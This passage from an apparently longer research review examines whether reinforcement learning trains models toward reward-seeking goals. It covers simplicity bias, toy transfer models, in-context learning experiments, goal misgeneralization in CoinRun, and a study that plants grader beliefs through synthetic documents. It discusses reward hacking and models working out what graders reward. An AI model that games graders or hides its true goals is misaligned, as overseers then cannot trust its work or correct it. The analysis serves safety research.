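To find out whether this leaning affects learning, they weakened it in one type of network by drawing the starting weights from a wider range, which makes complicated functions more common. They trained networks with the original and the weakened leaning on 64 of the inputs until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. The networks with the weakened leaning did much worse when the correct function was simple, and both kinds did badly when it was very complicated.

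Even in the networks with the weaker leaning towards simple functions, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. But the number of functions doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so the complicated functions together were still more likely than the simple ones. In the ordinary networks, the leaning towards simplicity and the greater number of complicated functions roughly cancelled out, so a random network was about as likely to compute a function at one level of complexity as at another.

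Suppose a list of task-specific goals is 20 bits longer than a success goal, and each extra bit halves a policy's starting probability. The success goal is then about a million times as likely as that particular list. But if some entries can vary without affecting the score, so that a million different lists score equally well, those lists together are about as likely as the success goal. Extra bits therefore make goal lists less likely overall only if those bits must be right to earn the score.

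Mingard and colleagues also found that gradient descent reaches each function about as often as random sampling would if we kept only the samples that fit the training data. If this held for policies, the starting distribution would determine which of two equally high-scoring policies training was more likely to reach. However, the bound is only an upper limit on each function's probability. It prevents complicated functions from being common but doesn't guarantee that simple ones are.

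### Later tests of the leaning

Researchers disagree about how much of the preference comes from the network's architecture and how much from gradient descent. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, compared trained networks with randomly drawn ones that also fitted the training data perfectly. With few training examples, wider networks did better on new data, but only if they were trained with gradient descent. Deeper networks did worse whether they were trained or randomly drawn, so the architecture accounts for that effect.

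*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) puts more emphasis on the architecture, particularly ReLU, the simple rule that sets how strongly each unit responds in many networks. Its experiments replaced ReLU with rules learned for each dataset, and on some tasks the networks did better with a weaker preference for simplicity. Changing the architecture may therefore change which policies training favours.

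The preference also shows up in the order of learning. According to *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024), networks learn how common each answer is before they learn how answers depend on the input. An early preference for a simple rule can disappear with more training, so it is weak evidence about the final policy.

The most direct theoretical support comes from Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*. They consider a learner that picks weights uniformly at random from all those that fit the data, with no preference for simplicity. Suppose a small network of width w and depth d could explain the data, while the learner uses a large network of width W and depth D. With n training examples, the learner's error on new data is at most about

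$$\frac{w\,d\,W\,D}{n}$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. A large network can contain the small one in an enormous number of ways, so most of the weights that fit the data also give the right answers elsewhere. The result survives a limited number of wrong labels. The large network has to reproduce those labels, but it can still follow the simple rule on most new inputs. By analogy, a policy could learn exceptions for a few faulty graders without giving up a general rule.

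This bound gets worse as the large network gets wider, so it doesn't conflict with Peleg and Hein's finding that the benefit of width comes from gradient descent. The bound also depends on the depth of both networks. Small changes to the weights can badly disturb a deep computation, so fewer weight settings carry it out. If score inference needs many layers in sequence, that depth would make it less likely here, even without a penalty on running time. The theorem doesn't cover models that write out their reasoning.

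### What changes in reinforcement learning

All of these results come from supervised learning, where every training example includes the right answer. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces its own training data, which change as the policy changes. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *SimBa*, give this as a reason it's hard to compare simplicity after training, so they measured it in untrained networks. Of the several architectures they tested on simulated humanoids and dogs, those that started with simpler functions earned more reward.

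This shows that a bias towards simple functions can help reinforcement learning, but not that training finds policies whose goals have short descriptions. Lee and colleagues count a function as simple if its output changes smoothly with its input. A success goal may have a short description without being simple in this sense, because a small change in the evidence about the grader could lead to very different actions. Lee and colleagues also mainly enlarged the part of their networks that predicts future reward, because enlarging the part that chooses actions helped little.

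Swamy and colleagues (2026), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, found that simplicity plays a different role in fine-tuning language models. When checking an answer is easier than producing one, training can narrow the search by first learning a fairly simple grader and then searching only among policies that are optimal for it. But a policy with a general goal of success and one with a list of task-specific goals can both be optimal for the same simple grader.

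Language models also have a different starting point. Reinforcement learning begins with a pretrained network, so the functions that random weights tend to compute matter only through their effect on pretraining. How often the pretrained model already reasons in each way matters directly, because training can't reinforce reasoning that the model never produces.

Edward James Young and a colleague at Geodesic, a research group, studied this effect in a 2026 post called *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*. Their policy chooses among a few actions, and each action has an adjustable number θ that raises or lowers its probability π. The average update is

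$$\Delta\theta_i \propto \pi_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where r_i is the action's reward and r̄ is the policy's current average. If two actions share the highest reward, the bracket is the same for both, so the more common one gets the larger update. The ratio between their probabilities then keeps growing. A small lead at the start can decide the outcome, even though the grader has no preference between the two.

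When the policy learns from a limited number of attempts, one option can get ahead by chance. In runs that started with equal probabilities for all actions, different actions became dominant depending on which happened to come up early.

An action with a slightly lower reward can also lead for a while. In one of the post's examples, honest attempts at a task earn 0.8 on average and a hack earns 1. Suppose the model initially makes an honest attempt 20 per cent of the time, uses the hack 2 per cent of the time, and otherwise fails and earns nothing. The average reward is 0.18, so the updates are proportional to 0.2 × 0.62 = 0.124 for honest attempts and 0.02 × 0.82 = 0.016 for the hack. Honest attempts grow faster at first, but with enough training the hack becomes dominant. Similarly, a small penalty on tokens can eventually decide the outcome, but a run may stop long before then.

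The post also applies Young's model to motives. If two patterns of reasoning lead to the same actions in training, they have the same learning curves, and whichever was more common at the start comes to dominate. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that developers might therefore be able to influence an AI's motives by shaping what it explores, without keeping it from high rewards. Young's model has only one task, and the post calls for extending it to many.

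### A toy model of reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, a forum post from 2026, models training on many tasks. It divides attempts into those in which the model reasons about getting reward and acts on that reasoning, and those in which it doesn't. For each environment it uses three quantities:

- the propensity p, which is the share of attempts that involve reward-seeking
- the reward-seeking skill s, which is the average reward on those attempts
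- the local skill ℓ, which is the average reward on all other attempts

The expected reward in an environment is then

$$J = p\,s + (1-p)\,\ell$$

The post represents each quantity by one adjustable number, passed through an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Call these numbers z for the propensity, x for the reward-seeking skill and y for the local skill. If training follows the gradient of J, they change at the rates

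$$
\begin{aligned}
\dot z &= \alpha_z\, p(1-p)(s-\ell)\\
\dot x &= \alpha_x\, p\, s(1-s)\\
\dot y &= \alpha_y\,(1-p)\,\ell(1-\ell)
\end{aligned}
$$

The factors α are "learnabilities", which set how fast each quantity can change. The propensity rises as long as reward-seeking attempts earn more reward than other attempts. Each skill improves in proportion to how often the model uses it, and both skills can eventually reach the maximum score.

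As an invented example, suppose that in a single environment reward-seeking initially occurs in one attempt in a thousand and earns 0.6, other attempts earn 0.4, and all the learnabilities are 1. Then the propensity z rises at a rate of 0.0002, the reward-seeking skill x at 0.00024 and the local skill y at 0.24. The local skill improves about a thousand times as fast as the reward-seeking skill because the model practises it on nearly every attempt. The other attempts come to earn more than 0.6 before the propensity has noticeably changed, and reward-seeking stays rare.

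*Physics of RL* describes two ways reward-seeking can win in a single environment. It can start with a higher skill, provided that the local skill doesn't improve too fast, or it can start with no advantage but improve fast enough to overtake the local skill.

### What more environments do

The next factor in the post is transfer, which means that training in one environment also changes the model's behaviour in others. A model that learns to think about the grader in coding tasks may also think about the grader more often when writing essays, and what it learns about pleasing one grader may help it please another. Better programming habits, by contrast, may do little for its essays.

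The simplest case has N identical environments with equal transfer between every pair. If a fraction τ of each improvement carries over and the effects add up, each learnability becomes

$$\alpha_{\text{eff}} = \alpha\,[1 + (N-1)\,\tau]$$

so many environments behave like one in which some things are easier to learn. In the example above, let half of each improvement carry over for both the propensity and the skill of reward-seeking, and none for local skill. With 2,001 environments, the first two learnabilities are 1,001 times as large. All three quantities then start to change at similar rates, and reward-seeking takes over before the local skill can catch up.

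How many environments this takes depends on the starting propensity. The figures below come from running the equations until the outcome settles, with everything else in the example unchanged.

| Starting propensity | Environments needed, roughly |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 110 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 11,000 |

If the starting propensity is ten times lower, it takes ten times as many environments to make up for it. This is because, while reward-seeking is rare, its progress depends almost entirely on the propensity multiplied by the effective learnability, and the effective learnability grows in proportion to the number of environments. The boundary is therefore a nearly straight line on a log-log plot. *Physics of RL* reports the same shape for its own settings.

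The post also reports simulations of up to 10,000 environments with different starting skills and learnabilities, where transfer was weaker between less similar environments. Three ways of arranging the environments again gave nearly straight boundaries. Only the slopes of these boundaries are informative. The number of environments at the boundary has little meaning because the author rescaled the distances between environments to keep the simulations manageable.

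The result holds only if reward-seeking has a skill advantage on average and transfers at least as well as local skills. When the environments are identical, it has to transfer better than local skills. If local skills transfer equally well, extra environments speed up all three quantities by the same factor, so training finishes sooner but reward-seeking is no more likely to win.

### Objections to the model

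A commenter on the post said that the model should include a penalty for reward-seeking, and the author acknowledges leaving out penalties on the length of reasoning. We can add one by subtracting a fixed amount κ from the skill advantage, so that the propensity rises only while s − ℓ is greater than κ. If inferring the score takes 1,000 tokens, and each token is penalised by 0.00002 points, κ is 0.02. This has little effect at the start of the example, when the advantage is 0.2, but late in training it makes reward-seeking decline once the local skill is within 0.02 of the reward-seeking skill.

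However, a cost might not undo reward-seeking that has already taken over. In the run with 2,001 environments, the model almost stops making other kinds of attempt while the average reward for those attempts is still below 0.7. The local skill then gets almost no practice and never catches up. This result assumes that the two skills develop separately.

The same commenter questioned that assumption. Reward-seeking may depend on local skill, since a model that has worked out what the hidden tests check still has to write the code. If thinking about the grader adds nothing to what the model could already do, training won't favour it. The author had considered a version in which local skill also improves reward-seeking attempts, and expected reward-seeking to win more easily there. Both can be right, because shared skills stop reward-seeking from falling behind, but it still has to bring in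 enough extra reward to make up for the extra thinking it requires.

Another comment was that thinking about reward might help a model find good strategies and apply them in other tasks, but a drive specific to one context might point to the best strategies more directly and improve faster. In the coding task, a model that wants to make the tests pass already attends to the tests, while a model that wants a high score has to work out that the tests matter. Which goal training favours depends on how easily a model learns each one, and nobody has measured that.

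The classification of attempts also leaves out an important candidate, the goal generator, which turns each request into a suitable goal. As the first commenter pointed out, arithmetic transfers widely without being reward-seeking, so generality can't distinguish the two groups. The generator's attempts would be classified as local under the model, but its skill at choosing goals could transfer across environments as well as score inference does. Diversity would then favour both the generator and the success goal over a list of separate habits, without favouring the success goal over the generator.

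### No test of the diversity prediction yet

*Physics of RL* reports a simulation, and its author warns against taking the details seriously. The post proposes experiments on language models. Researchers would choose environments where reasoning about reward helps, fine-tune models to reason about it more or less often, and train them on one environment or several. They could measure whether reward-seeking transfers better than skills specific to one environment, and whether it can start out less common and still win out when models train on more environments.

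No published experiment appears to have tested the prediction about diversity. Young's post cites a demonstration in which reinforcement learning selected among policies that researchers had mixed into a language model. This supports the general idea that training selects among policies, but the mixture was artificial. OpenAI found that a model's sensitivity to what graders prefer increased during reinforcement learning. That fits a rising propensity but doesn't show that the number of environments caused the increase.

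### Transfer and length are different arguments

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives two reasons training might favour a single goal for all contexts. Training may reinforce a widely useful pattern in more situations, or it may be biased towards simple solutions. Either effect would make a success goal more likely as training becomes more diverse, so people can easily mistake evidence of one for evidence of the other.

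In the compression argument, each new environment makes the rival policies longer, and it doesn't matter how often the model reasoned about graders at the start. In the transfer argument, that starting frequency matters a great deal, because each new environment adds updates that strengthen the same pattern of reasoning. Training can then favour a long procedure over a short one if many environments strengthen the long one, or if the model almost never tries the short one.

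We could separate the two experimentally by fine-tuning two copies of a pretrained model so that one reasons about the grader in 1 per cent of its attempts and the other in 0.01 per cent, then giving both the same reinforcement learning. The copies would have nearly the same knowledge and abilities, so the bit counts for the candidate policies should be almost the same in both. Even if we count the hundredfold difference in propensity as a difference in length, it is less than 7 bits, compared with 19,950 bits between the success goal and the generator in the example with 20,000 environments.

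If length decides the outcome, both copies should end up with the same kind of policy. If transfer decides it, there should be a range of environment counts, about 110 to 11,000 in the toy example, where only the first copy becomes a reward-seeker.

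## Check the reasoning against small trained networks

Small networks let researchers compare storage with inference directly, because researchers can calculate what each strategy would predict on simple tasks. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict the next ball drawn from an urn. Each urn had its own mixture of colours, and training used a fixed set of urns. A network could store the mixture in every training urn and use the balls drawn to identify the current urn. It could instead ignore the training urns and estimate the mixture from the draws.

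Suppose training used only two urns of red and blue balls, one 90 per cent red and the other 10 per cent red. A tester draws seven red balls and three blue ones from a new urn. Those draws are 6,561 times as likely from the mostly red training urn as from the other, so a network that stores the training urns predicts an almost exactly 90 per cent chance that the next ball is red. A network that estimates the mixture from the draws, after adding one imaginary ball of each colour, predicts (7 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 67 per cent.

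Wurgaft and colleagues call these two strategies the memorising predictor and the generalising predictor. The memorising predictor resembles a goal list because it has an entry for each task and a way to recognise which entry applies. The generalising predictor resembles score inference because it uses a single procedure instead of entries, and the procedure's length doesn't depend on the number of tasks. In-context learning means working out a rule from examples in the input, without changing the weights.

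But a network can infer a task's rule without having the goal of scoring well. Suppose the tester starts rewarding wrong guesses. Neither predictor has an input that could show this change, so both keep predicting the most likely colour. For the same reason, none of the small-network experiments can show whether a network has a success goal, though they can show when training favours inference over storage. Testing for a success goal requires a model that can read about its grader, such as a large language model whose beliefs about the scoring a tester can change.

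### How many tasks before a network stops storing them

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, measured how many tasks it takes to move a network from storage to inference. Each of their tasks has a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The network sees up to 16 examples, each with an input x of eight numbers and a target

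$$y = w \cdot x + \text{noise}$$

and has to predict each target from the examples before it. Training draws w from a fixed pool of M lists. The inputs and the noise are new every time, so the network can memorise the tasks but not the examples.

The best predictor for tasks from the pool is a weighted average of the stored lists:

$$\hat w = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \big(y_j - w^{(i)}\cdot x_j\big)^2\Big)$$

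where σ² is the variance of the noise. The better a stored list fits the examples so far, the more weight it gets. For new tasks, the best predictor is ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a line to noisy data:

$$\hat w = (X^{\top}X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\top}y$$

Here X and y contain the examples so far and I is the identity matrix. The formula doesn't mention the pool at all.

Their main network was an eight-layer transformer, the type of network used for language models. With up to about 64 tasks, it behaved like the stored average and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. To find where it switched, Raventós and colleagues trained it on more sequences from the same tasks. The extra training made the network more like the stored average if the number of tasks was below a threshold, and more like ridge regression if it was above. The threshold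 was between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, or between 2,048 and 4,096 for a network with half the layers and half the width.

Above the threshold, the network used inference even though the stored average would have scored better on its training tasks. This is stronger evidence that training favors general solutions than equal scores would have been.

Running out of room to store the lists doesn't seem to be why the network switched. A pool of 16,384 lists contains 131,072 numbers. By a common rule of thumb, the layers of the main network have about 1.6 million parameters, so storing the pool at one parameter per number would take up about 8 per cent of them. The same rough count gives 8 per cent for the smaller network at 2,048 tasks. Raventós and colleagues also checked whether the network was just storing the lists imprecisely. They blurred the stored average by the amount that worked best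 on new tasks, and the transformer still did better than the blurred average.

With a large pool, the stored average takes both more bits and more computation than ridge regression. This experiment therefore doesn't test the trade-off seen in the maze, where the stored route was long but quick to use. The stored average has to compare every example with every list, which takes about 131,000 multiplications per example for 16,384 lists. Ridge regression needs only a few hundred operations to solve for eight unknowns, although it has to do many of them in sequence.

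Raventós and colleagues varied how hard the inference was by raising the number of values in each list from 8 to 16 and then 32. The threshold rose from roughly 16,000 tasks to 33,000 and then 66,000. Longer lists take more examples to infer but also more numbers to store, so the change doesn't isolate the difficulty of inference. The increase is still small given that the number of clearly different tasks grows exponentially with the length of the list.

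### A trade between fit and complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues explain the switch as a trade between how well a predictor fits the training tasks and how complex it is. They tested this on urns, on regression and on a classification task. After t steps of training on M tasks, the preference for memorising is

$$\eta = \gamma\, t^{\,1-\alpha}\,\big(L_{\text{gen}} - L_{\text{mem}}\big) \;-\; \ln 2\,\big(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta} - K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\big)$$

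L is a predictor's average error on the training tasks and K is its description length. The estimate of K is the smallest result from several file compressors run on the predictor's code and stored data. The values of α, β and γ are fitted to the trained networks' behaviour. The network's prediction is then a mixture of the two predictors, with the memorising predictor's share equal to 1/(1 + e^−η).

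Early in training, the first term is small, so the shorter predictor dominates. The memorising predictor nearly always makes smaller errors on the training tasks, so the first term grows as training continues and can eventually outweigh the difference in length. A network may therefore infer at first and memorise later. With more tasks, K_mem is larger, so the switch comes later.

The formula also gives the time of the switch, which is when η reaches zero:

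$$t^{*} = \left[\frac{\ln 2\,\big(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta} - K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\big)}{\gamma\,\big(L_{\text{gen}} - L_{\text{mem}}\big)}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

If α is 0.5, for example, and adding tasks doubles the numerator and halves the denominator, the switch comes 16 times later. If the two predictors make almost the same errors, the switch may never happen.

With only three fitted numbers, the formula matched the networks' predictions closely. On average, R² (the share of variation explained) was 0.97 in regression, rank correlation was 0.97 for the urns, and agreement was 0.92 in classification. The formula did less well on three versions of the classification task, where networks trained on few tasks memorised more than it predicted. To correct this, Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the code length of the generalising predictor by five. A program's compressed length is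 evidently an imperfect guide to how hard it is for a transformer to carry out.

If the same trade applies to policies, much depends on whether task-specific goals earn a higher score. If they earn the same score as the success goal, the first term is zero and the shorter policy keeps its advantage however long training lasts. If they earn slightly more, because they avoid a token penalty or include an essay judge's unstated preferences, that small gain matters more as training continues. A long run could then end with task-specific goals even if a success goal was favored at first.

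The exponent β bears on whether each extra bit halves a policy's chances, as the weighting 2^−K implies. Wurgaft and colleagues found that without β the formula penalised complexity far too heavily. If β were 0.5, for example, the 19,950-bit difference between the goal generator and the success goal at 20,000 environments would count as only about 25 bits. The fitted β also fell exponentially as they widened the layers between the attention steps, and the wider networks memorised more. This fits the view that length matters less in a network with parameters to spare. Nobody knows whether the trend continues in networks as large as language models, but if it does, the compactness argument is weaker for larger models.

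#### Does inference last above the threshold?

Wurgaft and colleagues think that every network would eventually turn towards memorising, though it might take very long training. This conflicts with a conclusion of Raventós and colleagues, who found that above the threshold, longer training brings the network closer to ridge regression. They also saw no change in the smaller network's threshold when they trained it four times as long. Wurgaft and colleagues measured the network's distance to both ridge regression and the memorising predictor. In their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the network kept getting closer to both, but it approached the memorising predictor faster.

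The two findings are compatible because a network can approach both predictors at once. The prediction of an eventual turn is an extrapolation, and some of Wurgaft and colleagues' own networks levelled off before fully switching to memorising. Gradually reducing the update size sometimes prevented the levelling off, but this effect was sensitive to small changes in the training set-up.

More recent work shows that a network can have more than two strategies. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) uses Markov chains, which are sequences where the next state depends only on the current one. A network can memorise the training chains, or it can generalise by estimating a new chain from the sequence. Either way, it can use how often each state occurs or how often one state follows another, which makes four strategies. With few training chains, the network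 briefly recognised the chain from how often each state occurred, then switched permanently to recognising it from how often one state followed another, which was more accurate. By analogy, a policy with a goal list might first recognise its environments from crude cues and later learn finer ones, without ever inferring what the grader rewards.

### Inference that appears and then fades

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), Singh, Chan and colleagues had already found a case in which inference appeared first and storage replaced it. They trained transformers to label handwritten characters. Each input had eight labelled images followed by an unlabelled one. Three of the eight showed the same character as the unlabelled image, so a network could find a match and copy its label. Every character also kept the same label throughout training, so the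 network could instead memorise the labels.

Singh and colleagues tested for copying by giving the characters random new labels in each input, and for memorised labels by leaving the matching character out of the input. They ran most of their experiments for 50 million training steps, whereas an earlier study with the same set-up had stopped after 500,000, before copying reached its peak. Copying rose, then faded away, while accuracy on memorised labels slowly increased and the training error kept falling.

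Using more characters slowed the fade. With the total fixed at 256,000 images, copying was stronger and lasted longer with 12,800 characters and 20 images of each than with 1,600 characters and 160 images of each. So variety between tasks favoured inference more than variety within them did. Networks with wider embeddings (longer lists of numbers to represent each item) also kept copying for longer, but deeper networks didn't.

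That result for width seems to contradict Wurgaft and colleagues, whose wider networks memorised more. The likely explanation is that the two studies widened different parts of the network. Wurgaft and colleagues widened the layers between the attention steps, where earlier research suggests that transformers store much of their knowledge. Singh and colleagues widened the channel that all parts of the network share, which probably reduced the competition between copying and memorising. Knowing that a network is bigger therefore isn't enough to predict which strategy wins.

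How often each task comes up also matters. An earlier study found that when a few characters are common and many are rare, networks can memorise the labels of the common ones and copy labels for the rest. In the worked example, a policy that mixed storage and inference in the same way had a low combined cost. Singh and colleagues found that a moderate imbalance made copying fade later, while an extreme one kept it from appearing at all.

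#### A small error in the inference

Singh and colleagues suspected that copying fades, even though it already solves the task, because it matches images slightly imperfectly. A network that copies has to compare two different drawings of the same character, and attention (the operation that does the comparing) always gives some weight to the wrong images. A network that has memorised the labels avoids this source of error.

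Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* by making the matching image identical to the one without a label. Copying then persisted. It also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer network, although it fades slowly in networks of that size anyway. Slightly lower accuracy was enough for storage to replace inference, even if the inference took little computation. A points counter on the screen is like the identical image, because a policy can read the score directly. An essay judge's tastes are more like a different drawing of the same character, so training is more likely to store them.

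The 2025 experiments also showed that the final strategy combined memorised labels with information from the input. The researchers used a two-layer network and only two labelled images per input. When they swapped the two labels, the fully trained network still gave the label it had learned in training. But when the correct label was missing from the input, it did little better than chance, because it used what it had learned only to choose between the labels in the input. A policy could similarly use a list of possible graders in the task and choose the one that usually applied in training.

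The two strategies overlapped from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, and they shared parts. As the network moved from copying to its final strategy, the first layer changed while the second barely did. The sharing also helped copying to form. A new network learned very slowly on data that only copying could solve, but it learned quickly when Singh and colleagues gave it the second layer of a network that had finished the original training. A success goal and a goal list could likewise share most of their parts, so a small change to the weights might turn one into the other. The finding also means that two strategies can help each other to form, which a comparison of finished policies would miss.

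### Why a general circuit can need smaller weights

The formula from Wurgaft and colleagues assumes a preference for short descriptions. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) proposed a mechanism that could produce something like this preference. In grokking, a network first memorises its training data and much later starts to get new cases right. Their main task was addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 12,769 possible questions, one for each ordered pair of numbers from 0 to 112.

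They trained one-layer transformers with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The total loss is

$$\text{prediction error} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\lVert\theta\rVert^{2}$$

where θ stands for the weights and α sets the strength of the penalty. A circuit, meaning a mechanism inside the network, is efficient if it gives confident answers with small weights. If two circuits both answer every training question correctly, the network can lower its loss by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other.

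Unlike a circuit that does the addition, a memorising circuit has to change for nearly every new training question. So Varma and colleagues predicted that as the training set grew, memorising would get less efficient and the addition circuit's efficiency would stay constant. Both predictions held in their experiments. To measure memorising by itself, they trained networks on random answers, which have no pattern to learn.

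Above a critical number of questions, the general circuit is more efficient. Varma and colleagues took networks that could answer every question and kept training them on a small part of the data. If that part was below the critical size, the networks' accuracy on other addition questions dropped to nearly zero. No new material had displaced the old skill, so the smaller training set alone caused the networks to lose the general circuit. Near the critical size, at least 6 of 200 networks ended with a mixture of both circuits and only middling accuracy. If policies behave similarly, a developer who trains a model on diverse tasks and then finishes on a narrow set could weaken a success goal that had formed earlier.

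Circuit efficiency follows the same pattern as description length in the bit count, and gradient descent responds directly to efficiency. But the explanation depends on weight decay, and networks sometimes grok without it, though more slowly. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself has an effect similar to that of weight decay. They also suggest that efficiency explains why a penalty on large weights preserved copying in the handwriting experiments. Copying lasted for as long as Singh and colleagues trained, unless they made the penalty too strong.

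Varma and colleagues found, as they had predicted, that the strength of weight decay made no difference to their critical size, but Raventós and colleagues found that stronger weight decay lowered the number of tasks at which their network switched. This is probably because both of Varma and colleagues' circuits fit the training data perfectly, so only their efficiency matters. In the regression tasks, storing the training tasks gives a smaller training error, and a stronger penalty helps to outweigh that advantage. If so, the penalty's strength would matter for a policy only if the candidates earn different scores.

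Varma and colleagues also note that their explanation requires a gap between the two kinds of circuit. Policies have no such gap, because a goal generator with a few stored corrections lies between a goal list and a success goal. Training that moves a policy away from the list might therefore stop at the generator.

### Agents that learn and agents with fixed rules

An agent that acts must also consider how much time it will have left to use what it infers. Lange and Sprekeler studied this in *Learning Not to Learn* (2020), where training across many tasks can produce either an agent that learns within its lifetime or one that follows a fixed rule.

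Suppose an agent faces a machine with two levers, one of which pays a point per pull on average while the other pays nothing. The left lever is the better one in 80 per cent of machines. An agent that always pulls left earns 0.8 points per pull on average. Another agent spends its first ten pulls testing both levers equally, which earns five points, and then always pulls the better one. Over H pulls the second agent comes out ahead if

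$$5 + (H - 10) > 0.8H$$

which means H must be more than 25. If the left lever is the better one in 95 per cent of machines, H must be more than 100. Adding more machines changes neither number as long as the proportions stay the same. A fixed rule can therefore win in very diverse training if the tasks are short or if one answer is nearly always right. For a language model, the ten test pulls correspond to the tokens and actions it spends on working out what the grader rewards.

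A limit on description length can also favour fixed rules. In *Where Do Heuristics Come From?* (2019), Binz and Endres trained recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, to learn two-lever tasks under a resource limit closely related to minimum description length. The models' behaviour varied in ways that resembled differences between people on the same task. Binz, Gershman and colleagues continued this work in *Heuristics from bounded meta-learned inference* (2022), where a limit on description length yields simple heuristics.

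This seems to conflict with the bit count, where the heuristic table was the longest candidate, but that table had a separate heuristic for every environment. A single rule that works fairly well everywhere, such as "pull whichever lever last gave a reward", needs only one entry. Pressure for short policies therefore favours score inference only if no simple rule scores nearly as well across the environments. Many coding tasks may well have such a rule, since a policy that follows "make the visible tests pass" will often pass the hidden tests too.

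### How often the coin must move

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) tests which of two goals an agent learns when both earn the same reward in training. It uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. It still played well, but it had learned to go right rather than to fetch the coin.

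They then trained agents on levels where the coin was sometimes in a random place. Moving the coin in 2 per cent of the training levels made the agents follow it far more reliably, and moving it more often helped further. An agent that ignored the coin in those levels would have lost at most 2 per cent of its possible reward, an average of 0.2 points per level, so training can correct a goal that loses very little reward. Even agents trained without moved coins missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so they had learned to follow it to some extent.

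A program generates each CoinRun level, so the agents had trained on many different layouts, enemies and obstacles. That variety made them skilful but didn't teach them which goal to pursue, because the coin was always next to the right-hand wall. Which goal an agent learns depends on how many environments don't reward following the familiar cue, and these may be a small fraction of the total. A run with a million coding tasks could contain very few in which the visible tests and the grader give different results.

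Other games in the same study suggest that a small separation isn't always enough. In a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the top right corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned points. Agents trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys were then tested on levels with the reverse ratio, where they usually collected every key before opening the remaining chests. The extra keys were useless, but every key had been worth collecting in training.

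Different parts of one agent can also learn different stand-ins for the score. In CoinRun, the part that predicts future reward had learned to value a location, but the part that chooses actions had not. Reading a value out of one part could therefore mislead us about the goal that drives the agent's behaviour.

An agent that always follows the coin still has a task-specific goal. Moving the coin taught the agents to pursue a goal that better matches the score, but it didn't teach them to find out what earns points. If the game started to reward jumping instead, nothing in these results suggests that they would stop following the coin.

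### What moved each result

| Experiment | Number and kind of tasks | Capacity | Training time | Cost or accuracy of inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raventós and colleagues, regression | Inference takes over between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks | Larger networks need more tasks before they switch, up to a point | More training favours storage below the threshold and inference above it | Doubling the length of the hidden list roughly doubles the threshold |
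| Wurgaft and colleagues, three kinds of task | More tasks favour inference and delay the switch to storage | Wider layers between attention steps favour storage | Longer training favours storage | – |
| *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Markov chains | With few chains, the network ends with storage | – | Crude recognition of the chain comes before accurate recognition | – |
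| Singh and colleagues (2023), handwriting | More characters slow the loss of inference | Wider embeddings slow the loss, while depth has no consistent effect | Inference appears, then gives way to storage | – |
| Singh and colleagues (2025), handwriting | – | – | Inference gives way to a hybrid that relies on stored labels | Inference persists when the match is exact |
| Varma and colleagues, modular addition | More training questions favour the general circuit | – | The general circuit takes longer to learn | – |
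| Langosco and colleagues, CoinRun | Moving the coin in 2 per cent of levels greatly improves the learned goal | – | – | – |

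## Test a language model trained by reinforcement learning

The simplest way to change what a language model believes about its grader is to state the grader's preference in the prompt, but capable models often treat such a statement as a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader's preference and the user's as a test, and submitted the code that the user preferred. A model might do that out of loyalty to the user or because it expects the tester to reward loyalty, and the tester can't tell which. The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, therefore changed models' beliefs through training rather than prompts.

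### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Synthetic document finetuning trains a model on invented documents that treat some claim as true. For each claim, Højmark and colleagues had a language model write about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. They then trained the model under test to predict this text, as in pretraining, and it could usually recall the claim when asked. The documents describe what a grader rewards but don't show an AI model acting on it, because the model under test could otherwise have copied that behaviour.

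Most of the claims were about Python style choices that have no correct answer. For example, a program can build a list in one line (a list comprehension) or step by step in a loop, and it can put text in single or double quotes.

Teaching a model a single belief was too ambiguous a test of its goal. If a model learns that graders reward comprehensions and starts to write them, it may want to please the grader, or it may assume that users like them too. In an early trial, the researchers gave a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership documents about a fictional EU law that required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, and it wrote comprehensions.

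The final method gives a second party the opposite preference. One copy of the model learns that the grader G prefers a feature f and that the other party D prefers its opposite, ¬f. Another copy learns the reverse. If R is the share of programs that contain f, the gap is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

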